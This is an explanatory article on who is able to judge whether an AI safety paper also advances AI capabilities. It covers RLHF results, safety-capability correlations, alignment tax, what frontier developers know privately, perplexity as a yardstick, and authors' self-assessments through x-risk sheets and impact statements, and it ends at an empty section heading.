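# Who is in a position to judge whether an AI safety paper advances AI capabilities

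## What the judge has to decide

AI safety research studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm, whether through misuse or because the systems themselves go wrong. A safety paper is any research result, published or not, whose stated aim is to make AI systems safer. Some of these results also help developers build more capable systems, and someone then has to decide whether that matters.

Suppose a person asks an AI assistant to clear old photographs off a phone, and the assistant deletes the wedding pictures because they are old. Researchers then find a way to train assistants to infer more accurately what a user means. This makes the assistant safer, because fewer people lose pictures they wanted to keep. But the same training also helps it write better code from a vague description, so its maker can sell it for jobs it used to do badly, even if nobody intended that commercial gain.

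General capabilities are how well a system performs across ordinary tasks such as reasoning, coding and planning. A safety paper has a capability side effect, also called a capabilities externality in the literature, if it increases general capabilities or speeds up their development. The judge is the person or body that decides whether a safety paper has a side effect worth acting on.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare a model's answers. The developer trains a second model to predict which answers the raters would prefer, then adjusts the first model until its answers score well on that prediction. Interpretability researchers try to understand how AI systems work internally. A preprint is a paper that its authors post online before peer review, in which other researchers in the field vet it for a journal or conference.

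RLHF is a larger version of the photograph example. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to make language models do what their users intended. Raters preferred answers from an RLHF-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size) to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should stick to a supplied text, the RLHF-trained models invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Safety researchers and sales departments would both want that reduction, and people in the field still dispute which group RLHF helped more.

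### Models A, B and C

Many later discussions of the problem start from an example in Hendrycks and Mazeika's *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022). A researcher tries to raise model A's score on some safety measure. Models B and C both score higher than A, but B is no more capable than A, while C is more capable. C's extra capability is the externality. Hendrycks and Mazeika did not call this extra capability bad in itself, since a more intelligent system avoids more accidents but can also do more damage. They regarded C's overall effect on safety as unclear and B's as clearer.

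Work towards truthfulness can improve both safety and capabilities. They split truthfulness into accuracy (being right), calibration (being as confident as one's record warrants) and honesty (reporting what one believes). Work on accuracy is capabilities work, so they advised researchers who want to improve safety without advancing capabilities to work on calibration and honesty.

They advised measuring how much a method changes the safety score and how much it changes a standard correlate of general capabilities, such as accuracy at classifying photographs. They offered two standards for judging the result. The looser one is a better ratio of safety to capabilities, while the stricter one requires researchers to avoid capability side effects altogether. A method with a large safety gain and a small capability gain passes only the looser standard, so two competent judges can accept the same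 numbers and still disagree about the paper.

The interpretability paper *Representation Engineering* (2023) falls near B in the picture by its own account. Its "x-risk sheet", a questionnaire designed by Hendrycks and Mazeika, says that the underlying model stays fixed and the method only nudges its behaviour. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) is a good example of C. It compares training a model to grade solutions to mathematics problems using the correctness of the final answer with training it on human labels for each step. The paper presents step-by-step labelling as the safer option because it rewards reasoning that people have endorsed. This method also worked better. When the grader had to pick the best of 100 attempts at recent science and mathematics exam questions, the step-trained grader picked a correct one 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8%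 for the answer-trained grader.

A safety method can also make a model worse at ordinary tasks, which researchers call the alignment tax or safety tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) collects several studies in which safety training lowered general performance. So a judge has to determine whether a method raises or lowers capabilities, and by how much.

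### Why a correlation does not settle it

A tempting shortcut is to check whether more capable models score higher on the safety benchmark where a paper reports progress, and to treat the paper as capabilities work if they do.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, supplied the figures that make the shortcut possible. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen capability benchmarks. Each model's overall capabilities score was the weighted sum of its benchmark scores that varied most across models (the first principal component, which captured about 71% of the variation). They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and correlated the rankings. The correlation was 82.2% for ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, and −66.8% for a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The negative figure means that more capable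 models tended to be more sycophantic. The paper was targeting "safetywashing", the presentation of capability gains as safety progress, and the method is useful for that purpose.

It doesn't measure what a new method does, though. Write $g$ for a model's capabilities score and $s$ for its safety score. The correlation is a fact about many different models,

$$\mathrm{corr}_{m}(g_m, s_m),$$

whereas the A/B/C picture concerns one model before and after a change:

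$$\Delta g = g_{\text{after}} - g_{\text{before}}, \qquad \Delta s = s_{\text{after}} - s_{\text{before}}.$$

A technique can improve a safety benchmark score without improving capabilities, even if the two are highly correlated across models. The Brier score, which grades a model's stated probabilities against what turned out to be true, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across chat models. But Ren and colleagues point out that it may isolate calibration when researchers compare techniques on a single model. A technique that only rescales a model's confidence, without changing its answers, improves the Brier score but not accuracy. Someone who judged that technique by the benchmark's correlation would wrongly conclude that it advances capabilities. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make, because a particular training method can raise capabilities along with the safety score even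 when the benchmark's correlation is low.

The correlations also depend on which models go into them. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) summarised the study on a forum, where a reader objected that newer models tend both to be more capable and to have had more safety work, which would produce a correlation by itself. adamk agreed that nobody should read the figures as causal, and that they vary with the choice of models and capability benchmarks. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) later tested how well models recognise harmless records of AI agents at work. The correlation between that score and MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, was 0.85 on the first nine models but 0.16 on twenty.

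The judge also has to check the claimed safety gain. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks nominally on the same subject often ranked the models quite differently. The accuracy score of BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. A paper that reports progress on that score may therefore have little safety gain to weigh against its effect on capabilities.

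### Four questions

What the judge needs to know comes down to this:

1. Does the method raise general capabilities where its authors tested it?
2. Would it do so in the largest models?
3. Would developers have had it anyway?
4. Is the effect large enough to act on?

Only the effect in the tested models can be read off the paper. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) has the arithmetic in a convenient form. Let $\Phi$ be the score on a set of general tests, $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ the model before safety training and $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ the model after it. The alignment tax is

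$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}}).$$

A positive number means safety training reduced the model's general ability, and a negative number means it improved that ability as a side effect. If the paper omits the comparison, anyone with the model and the code can run it.

The choice of tests still matters a great deal. Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF lowered scores on several public language benchmarks, including tests of reading comprehension and French–English translation, and they had to adjust the training to reduce the losses. But on requests like those OpenAI's customers sent, raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to the same-sized model without it 85% of the time. A judge who looked only at the public benchmarks would have recorded a loss in capabilities and missed that RLHF made the product far more useful.

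It is harder to judge whether the effect carries over to the largest models, because a method that makes small models worse can make large ones better. Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic applied RLHF to models of many sizes and averaged each model's scores on seven standard language tests (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022). The small models got worse, but the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters got better when they had to answer without worked examples. In a footnote, the team warned that alignment work on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones. If the team had tested only the small models, a careful reader would have found no capability gain in the paper and would have been wrong about the larger models, which were the ones that mattered commercially.

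The mathematics grader leaves a similar gap. Lightman and colleagues used it only to choose among solutions that a fixed model had already written. They called training that model against the grader a natural next step but deliberately left it out. They also did not know how far their result would extend beyond mathematics. Someone at a company that trains the most capable models might be able to find out by experiment, while an outsider has to extrapolate.

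The judge also has to estimate what developers would have known or built without the paper. Bai and colleagues named two recent projects as particularly similar to theirs, Google's LaMDA and OpenAI's InstructGPT, which Ouyang's team had posted the month before. A judge who credited the Anthropic paper with everything RLHF later did for chatbots would greatly overstate its effect. Its contributions were narrower, such as a routine for retraining the models on fresh human feedback about once a week. But a list of related work covers only what is public. If another company had already built the same routine privately, the paper's effect on capabilities was even smaller, and readers would have no way of knowing that.

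Finally, the judge has to decide how large a side effect on capabilities must be to count as material, and the field has no agreed threshold. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which adds synthetic documents to training data to make models better behaved, describes the effect on general capabilities as marginal. This may well be right, but a benchmark result doesn't show how much sooner anyone will build a stronger system. That depends on how many developers adopt the method and what else they lack. The judge also has to weigh false clearances, which pass papers that have a material side effect, against false alarms, which flag papers that have none. A lower threshold leads to fewer false clearances but more false alarms, and no experiment can determine how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one false clearance.

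If developers already had what a paper describes, that almost settles the question, because a paper that changes nothing about what they know or build has no side effect to judge. Finding no gain in the tested models doesn't settle it, since the gain may appear only at scale.

### Four tests of a judge

To answer these questions, the judge first needs technical expertise. The judge has to notice which general test is missing from a results table, see that a 95% correlation across models may be irrelevant to a change within one model, and have some sense of which small-model results hold for larger models.

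A judge can't learn from expertise alone what a company has already tried, so they also need access to private facts. These facts help the judge decide how a method would perform on the largest models and what would have happened without the paper. They also help the judge estimate the size of the advance, because a method's value depends on what is currently holding developers back.

A judge's independence matters most when the question can't be settled by measurement. A before-and-after score somewhat limits how far a biased reader can stray, but a guess about what rivals would have discovered by next spring has almost no such check. A judge with a conflict of interest (a stake in the verdict that could bias it) can then reach the convenient answer without knowingly cheating. The stake isn't always money, since a critic who has publicly attacked a line of research has one too. *Lessons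 from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), written by outside reviewers of a company's argument that one of its systems was safe, expects external review to counter confirmation bias as well as conflicted incentives.

People with access to a company's private facts tend to be less independent of it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes committees that decide whether to restrict a result. Each would include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no tie to the study and an outside expert. When the relevant knowledge is proprietary, the company's own safety team, who know the private facts but work for the company, would take the outside expert's seat. The proposal still requires a named external reviewer for claims above a certain tier.

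The remaining test is whether the judge sees the paper early enough to change it and has the power to do so. Ren and colleagues posted *Safetywashing* as a preprint in July 2024 and presented it at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, on 12 December, more than four months later. If the paper had contained a method that sped up capabilities work, even a correct objection at the conference would have come after every interested developer had had time to read it. A judge who sees a draft before its release can still ask for a delay or for the removal of a technical detail, provided that somebody is obliged to listen.

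## Facts that only developers hold

Researchers outside the large companies test a method on the models they can afford to train and compare it with what others have published. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, often also know whether they already use the method, whether it still works at large scale, whether it adds to their training recipe or duplicates part of it, and what happened when they tried something similar and failed. They rarely publish these facts, which can reverse a judgment about whether a safety paper advances capabilities.

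OpenAI had a method for training reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, long before the public did. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, recalled in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that a project called RLSlow gave the company its first convincing results in mid-2023. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. If a university group had published a similar method in early 2024 because models that reason in writing are easier to monitor, outsiders would reasonably have called the paper a large capability advance, but OpenAI would have learned little from it. Such cases are likely to recur, since Pachocki also wrote that concrete progress on alignment has generally been intertwined with general progress in AI.

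### A compute saving, with invented numbers

A company often has a technique that only partly overlaps with a paper's method. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety paper's training method also reaches the same performance with 20% less compute. A developer already has an unpublished trick that saves 15%, and using both saves 22%.

If the ordinary recipe costs 1 unit of compute, the developer already pays only 0.85. With the paper's method added, it would pay 0.78. So the paper saves this developer

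$$1 - \frac{0.78}{0.85} \approx 0.08,$$

or about 8% of what it now spends. If the method fails on the developer's largest models, the saving is nil. The same paper can have quite different effects on other developers:

| Developer's situation (invented) | Cost before the paper | Cost after it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no trick of its own | 1.00 | 0.80 | 20% |
| Has a trick that works independently of the method | 0.85 | 0.68 | 20% |
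| Has a trick that partly overlaps with the method | 0.85 | 0.78 | about 8% |
| Already uses the method | 0.80 | 0.80 | none |
| Has a trick, and the method fails at scale | 0.85 | 0.85 | none |

A judge who treats any saving above 10% as material would flag the paper based on its published figure. The same judge would clear it for the developer whose trick overlaps with the paper's method, because adding the method would save that developer 10% or less. Knowing that the trick exists isn't enough to reach this second verdict, because someone has to run the trick and the method together to measure the overlap.

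Researchers who have tested such combinations of public methods have had mixed results. They often measure a method by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one. (A 20% saving is a gain of 1.25 times.) Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested a series of well-known improvements to language models, starting from an older design called the LSTM. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a combined gain of 21.7 times, but the measured gain was 7.9 times. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) suggested that combining several post-training enhancements for the same task would bring diminishing returns.

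The gains from different changes don't always overlap, though. In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Sengupta (2026) combined five published changes in a small language model and found that their gains mostly added up, with small interactions that reappeared in repeated runs. An outside judge therefore can't apply a standard discount for overlap. The discount depends on the particular recipe, and frontier developers keep much of theirs secret.

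### Gains that change with scale

A published gain can shrink in later tests, as happened with new optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training. Many papers had claimed that these trained language models up to twice as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tuned each optimizer carefully and compared them at four model sizes. The best ones were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 0.1 billion parameters, a 29% saving in compute, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion, a 9% saving.

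Many claims that a new optimizer doubled training speed came from comparing it with a badly tuned baseline. Changing only the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment to the model is, made a widely copied AdamW recipe up to twice as fast on a small model. A company with a well-tuned recipe would have noticed the weak baseline at once, but a reviewer who trusted it would have greatly overestimated the gain. Wen and colleagues noted that few developers had adopted the new optimizers for large training runs, with the Chinese model Kimi K2 as the notable exception.

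But the shrinkage may depend on tuning. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports a stable speed-up of about 1.4 times for three of the new optimizers, on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. That result required a particular rule for changing the training settings as the model grows. Under another common rule, the speed-up from Muon, one of the three, fell below 1.1 times at the largest size. So two competent teams can test the same optimizer and disagree about whether it matters. All of these models are far smaller than frontier models, so a developer that has tried the optimizer on a much larger one has better evidence than either team.

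Gains can also grow with scale, as they did when Anthropic tried RLHF on models of different sizes. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a more demanding one. They estimated a gain of about 77 times at the scale of the largest training runs of 2017. Most of the other changes they tested gave about the same modest gain at every size. In their reconstruction of progress up to 2023, two changes that matter more at larger scale, the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data, accounted for 88% of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. If that pattern still holds, a judge who sees only small experiments will rarely clear a paper wrongly, but the papers wrongly cleared will include some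 of the most important ones.

### What failed attempts show

Developers run many experiments that don't work and publish hardly any of them. If a developer has already tried a paper's method on its own large models and found that it didn't improve their capabilities, the paper probably won't advance capabilities there.

The reason for the failure matters, however. A company might have tried Muon with the wrong scaling rule, measured a speed-up of less than 1.1 times and dropped it. A later paper with a better rule could give that company a speed-up of 1.4 times, even though an outsider would see it as a minor note on tuning. A past failure can therefore make a paper less important or much more important, and a judge who hears only that the method didn't work can't tell which.

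In *The Missing Feedback Loop in AI Safety Research*, Necula (2026) proposes that companies routinely report what they find when they apply methods from independent safety research to their own models. Necula mainly wants to help outside researchers choose what to work on, but the reports would also help outside judges, who now have to guess whether a method still works at scale and whether anyone has already tried it.

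### How far internal models run ahead

Developers can also test methods on models that nobody else can use. The best public evidence of how far ahead these models are comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff worked at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, for eleven weeks between August and October 2026 to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

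Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Internal models affected this result. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) argues that public models alone could suggest a single jump, at a model called Mythos, and otherwise steady progress. That reading became very hard to defend once internal models were included.

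Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* uses METR's chart to calculate the daily gap between Anthropic's best internal model and its best public one. From late February to late September 2026, the internal model was ahead by about 5 points on average. These points are on Anthropic's version of an index maintained by the research group Epoch. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* reports that the frontier on Epoch's index has risen by 16.6 points a year. If the two scales are roughly comparable, 5 points is between three and four months of progress, or less at Anthropic's recent pace. The chart dates each internal model from when most employees could use it, so a small team may have had it earlier.

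In a 2026 risk report, Anthropic described one of these models, the unreleased "Model 2", as a noticeable improvement for many internal tasks, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. Staff used it heavily for coding and generating data, but the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release.

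By November the reported gap was larger. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who described the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI and said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The sources were anonymous, and "far more powerful" is not a measurement. But an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so at least one internal model had an extraordinary ability. The gap may also have widened since the earlier period covered by Brinton's average.

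The gap between companies' internal and public models doesn't show that the companies have many secret methods, or that any good idea in a safety paper must already be in use somewhere. An internal model can be ahead because it is larger, because it has only just finished training, or because safety testing has delayed its release. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, and guessed that perhaps 80% of it was due to AI. But AI can speed up research by doing ordinary engineering faster, without anyone finding a new training method.

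Anthropic's redactions are better evidence of secrets. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could speed up its competitors' work. The missing material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which a judge would want when deciding how much a new method is worth. So Anthropic apparently believes it knows things that would help its rivals. An outside judge should therefore be less sure of any estimate of what developers would have known without a paper, but still cannot tell whether that paper's method is among the secrets.

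### Inside evidence can be weak too

People inside a company can misread its data or find it inconclusive. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to combine it. Anthropic conceded in its risk report that its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in its models' capabilities. Such tests are no use for judging a paper, because a method could make a model considerably better without changing its score.

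Some of the evidence that developers hold is poor. In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey. Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative answer, and METR's earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. METR recommended a bigger sample and more finely graded answers.

The public version of a finding can also be firmer than the private one. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had access to the private version, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models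 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a measurement that they had long kept private, and then disagreed about what it was good for. The measurement concerns pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Developers cut text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and record how much probability the model gives to each token that actually comes next. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the loss is

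$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}),$$

and perplexity is $e^{L}$. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

On 22 November Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures, measured on internal code that the company had kept out of training. As The Rupture Brief reported in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76, a fall in perplexity from 2.7 to 2.1. In a passage quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), Pachocki argued that surprising new capabilities come mainly from such reductions in loss, and expected more of them at around 0.68 to 0.70. Pachocki therefore proposed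 that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they could monitor their models better.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he called loss an excellent research tool but saw serious drawbacks in basing a limit on it. One is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good outputs. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index, according to The Rupture Brief. Kaplan warned that companies under a limit on pretraining would do more reinforcement learning instead, which might be more dangerous.

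The two companies' figures aren't comparable either, because each measures loss on its own private code. They also split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. In a made-up example, two models predict a document equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If one company splits the document into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, they will report losses of 1.0 and 0.8. That difference has nothing to do with ability, yet it is almost as large as OpenAI's whole improvement from 0.99 to 0.76.

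Outsiders could check part of the dispute on models whose parameters anyone can download. Ivanov took 19 such reasoning models, corrected for differences in how they split text, and estimated that capability at a fixed perplexity still rose by 6.9 points a year. That is 52% as fast as the 13.3 points a year for the best downloadable models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). This supports Kaplan's objection, though Ivanov was unsure whether the result carries over to the companies' private models. OpenAI's own chart suggests something similar. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed that it shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later and was far more capable.

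The verdict on a safety paper can depend on whether the judge measures capabilities by pretraining loss or by a capability index. RLHF and many other safety methods change a model after pretraining, so they don't affect its pretraining loss. A judge inside OpenAI who relied on that figure alone would have cleared the RLHF work behind ChatGPT, while a judge with a capability index might have flagged it.

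### What one company can't see

Before this exchange, each company could only guess at the other's loss curve. Kaplan said that developers rarely share such data, and Pachocki had hesitated to publish it because it would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted by Mowshowitz). If companies hide even a summary score from each other, they probably know little about each other's training methods.

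So a company that says "we already had this" can answer only for itself. In the invented example, a developer that already uses the method gains nothing from the paper, while a rival with no trick of its own saves 20%. An employee of the first company could check all of its private information and still wrongly conclude that the paper doesn't advance capabilities. Likewise, someone at OpenAI could have truthfully said that the company learned nothing new from the imagined paper of early 2024, without knowing whether it would save Google or Anthropic a year of work.

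## When the authors judge their own paper

A safety paper usually gets its first verdict from the people who wrote it. They can make a self-assessment, a judgement of their own paper, before anyone else knows the paper exists. The x-risk sheet, which Hendrycks and Mazeika published in an appendix, is a form for doing this. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster.)

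### The x-risk sheet

Researchers fill in the sheet themselves and attach it to their paper, and nobody else has to approve it. Items 1 to 8 cover how the work would reduce the risks of advanced AI, and items 9 to 15 cover its effect on capabilities and any remaining doubts.

One of the completed examples covers *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, an earlier paper that Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote with others. The paper labels the actions in 25 text adventure games as moral or immoral and develops a method for making AI players behave better. The table below gives the authors' own answers to items 9, 10, 12 and 15. The answers to items 11, 13 and 14 are what an outsider might enter after reading the authors' description of the work.

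| Item | What it asks | Answer for the Jiminy Cricket paper | Does it rest on the authors' word alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | How does the work improve safety more than capabilities? | The games overlap with an existing collection, so they add little for training raw ability. The paper is only about safety. | Partly. Anyone can compare the collections, but "only about safety" is the authors' description. |
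| 10 | How might it speed up capabilities? | The team modified a popular software library so that GPT-2 generated text more efficiently. | No. Anyone with the code can time it. |
| 11 | Does it advance tasks that capabilities researchers already work on? | Possibly, since researchers already used text games to develop AI agents. | No. The earlier research is public. |
| 12 | Does it help with general goals such as reasoning, planning or efficiency? | Box left empty. | **Yes** |
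| 13 | Does general cognitive ability or education strongly predict the skill? | Unclear for moral behaviour. | No, but the answer needs outside evidence. |
| 14 | Does it improve safety by improving capabilities? | Apparently not. The method holds back immoral actions. | No. Game scores with and without the method would test it. |
| 15 | What else is worth mentioning? | The speed-up was a minor part of the work, and other tools already offered similar ones. | **Yes** |

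The empty box at item 12 is the doubtful answer. That item lists "efficiency", and the authors had just written under item 10 that their change "contributes to general capabilities research". They left the box empty because they thought the change made little difference, given the other tools. They may well be right, but they didn't name those tools or say how large the speed-up was. Readers have to trust their estimate of how much difference the change made, and a biased judge has the most freedom in making that kind of estimate.

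Hendrycks and Mazeika follow the same pattern in two of their other examples. In the sheet on adversarial training, which makes image classifiers harder to fool, they mention that related work had improved language models, but leave items 11 and 12 empty because this was a one-off gain outside the paper. In the sheet on a method for detecting unusual inputs, they say the method might make training more efficient, but leave item 12 empty because it had brought little such benefit so far. So in all three cases where they identified a route to greater general capabilities, they also found a reason not to tick the box. They hadn't written the adversarial training paper, so pride in their own work can't fully explain this.

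The sheet doesn't require either of the two measurements Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend, the change in the safety score and the change in general capabilities, so an author can complete it with arguments alone. The adversarial training sheet is more convincing than most because it reports two effects that other researchers can check: the method lowers accuracy on ordinary images and considerably increases the computation needed for training.

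The sheet is still better than saying nothing, because authors who fill it in make specific claims that a critic can dispute one by one. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many researchers have used it. Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in five sheets for their own paper, three of them about other people's work. *Representation Engineering*, which they wrote with others, includes a sixth. All six come from the sheet's designers and their collaborators, so they are weak evidence of how a reluctant author would fill one in.

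### What authors wrote when they had to

In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its possible effects on society, good and bad. This was a much larger trial of self-assessment, although most of the papers were not about AI safety.

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. They averaged 169 words. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, for instance by writing "not applicable", including 25% of theory papers and 2% of papers on applications. On average, words meaning "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement and words meaning "negative" 3.6 times, and words for strengths were about twice as common as words for limitations. Ashurst and colleagues called these counts a crude proxy, and a mostly positive statement may be accurate if the work does more good than harm. In a small survey they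 cite, just under half of the authors had spent less than an hour on their statement.

The paper that introduced GPT-3 had the longest statement, at 4,337 words. Ashurst and colleagues praised its detailed treatment of misuse, fairness and energy use. But someone judging the paper's effect on capabilities would also have wanted to know how much sooner other companies would build such models because of it. The conference hadn't asked about that, and even conscientious authors can overlook a harm they aren't asked about.

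Other authors did mention capability gains. In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) identified themes in 300 randomly chosen statements from the same conference. Efficiency came up in 30% of them, the ability of methods to generalise in 15.3% and accuracy in 12.7%. Authors mostly presented all three as benefits, often without connecting them to any effect on society. Yet the list at item 12 of the x-risk sheet includes efficiency, and Hendrycks and Mazeika class work on accuracy as capabilities work. This suggests that a judge can learn much from authors about what their method improves, but draw a different conclusion.

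Only 10.3% of the statements discussed when effects might arrive or whether the work would hasten them, and these rarely did more than separate immediate effects from later ones. Some authors also argued that their work would make little difference. One team wrote that its method improved on existing capabilities without adding a radically new one, and so was unlikely to help anyone misuse the technology. This is much the same argument as the one behind the empty box for Jiminy Cricket, and the same objection applies.

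### Forecasts that could turn out wrong

Neither study could test whether the statements were correct, because nobody knew the papers' true effects. A survey at the following year's conference tested authors' judgement better, though on another subject. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, asked everyone who had submitted a paper to NeurIPS 2021 to estimate its chance of acceptance. They told the authors that the conference had accepted about 21% of submissions over the previous four years. The median estimate was 70%, but the conference accepted 25.8% of submissions.

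Estimates of up to 35% were close to the actual acceptance rates. Above that, a higher estimate didn't mean a better chance. Rastogi and colleagues graded the forecasts with the Brier score,

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the estimated probability and $y_i$ is 1 for an accepted paper and 0 for a rejected one. Lower is better. Someone who had read none of the papers and gave each a 25% chance would have scored about 0.19. The authors whom the conference had invited to oversee other reviewers, its most senior group, scored 0.33. They knew both their own papers and how the conference worked, and still did worse than a person who knew only the acceptance rate.

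Authors were better at comparing their papers than at predicting whether each would be accepted. When the conference accepted only one of two papers that an author had ranked by scientific contribution, the author had ranked the rejected paper higher 34% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Co-authors who ranked the same two papers disagreed with each other almost as often, in 32% of cases.

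If this carries over to side effects, asking authors which of their papers is most likely to advance capabilities would be more useful than asking whether a particular paper crosses a threshold. It would also help to ask co-authors separately, because a sheet written as "we" can hide disagreement between them. But the analogy is loose. Acceptance depends partly on luck with reviewers, and the survey received only 26.7% of the possible responses. The bias may also run in a different direction. Authors who exaggerate a paper's importance will tend to exaggerate its side effects too, but they also want it judged harmless, which gives them a reason to understate those effects. We can't tell from the survey which tendency is stronger.

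### Seeing a risk and acting on it

Even an author who recognises a side effect may do nothing about it. The closest evidence comes from research on AI agents that break into computer systems, which can help defenders find weaknesses but also help attackers. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) checked how 54 papers on such agents, published between 2023 and 2026, dealt with ethics. One researcher coded the papers against eleven ethical dimensions, two language models coded them again, and both researchers reviewed every disagreement.

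They found that 57% of the papers stated that the work could be misused, but only 15% reported a concrete countermeasure, such as restricting access to the code or advising defenders on attacks by AI agents. The figure rises to 33% if generic security advice is counted. By contrast, 91% described precautions to keep the agent from doing damage during the experiment.

Recognizing possible misuse did seem to encourage some action. Among papers that acknowledged it, 52% offered at least generic advice, compared with 9% of the others. Concrete countermeasures appeared in 23% and 4% respectively, a difference that could easily be chance in a sample of this size. The study also measures only what authors reported, and 43% of the papers didn't say whether their code was available. Some of those authors may have withheld it for safety.

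Misuse of a hacking tool is easier to imagine than a paper slightly speeding up AI research, so safety researchers will probably recognise side effects less often than these authors recognised misuse. Safety researchers may also neglect what happens when models improve. Only 17% of the hacking papers mentioned that future models would change how well their agents worked, and two said this would make abuse more dangerous.

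### The RLHF dispute

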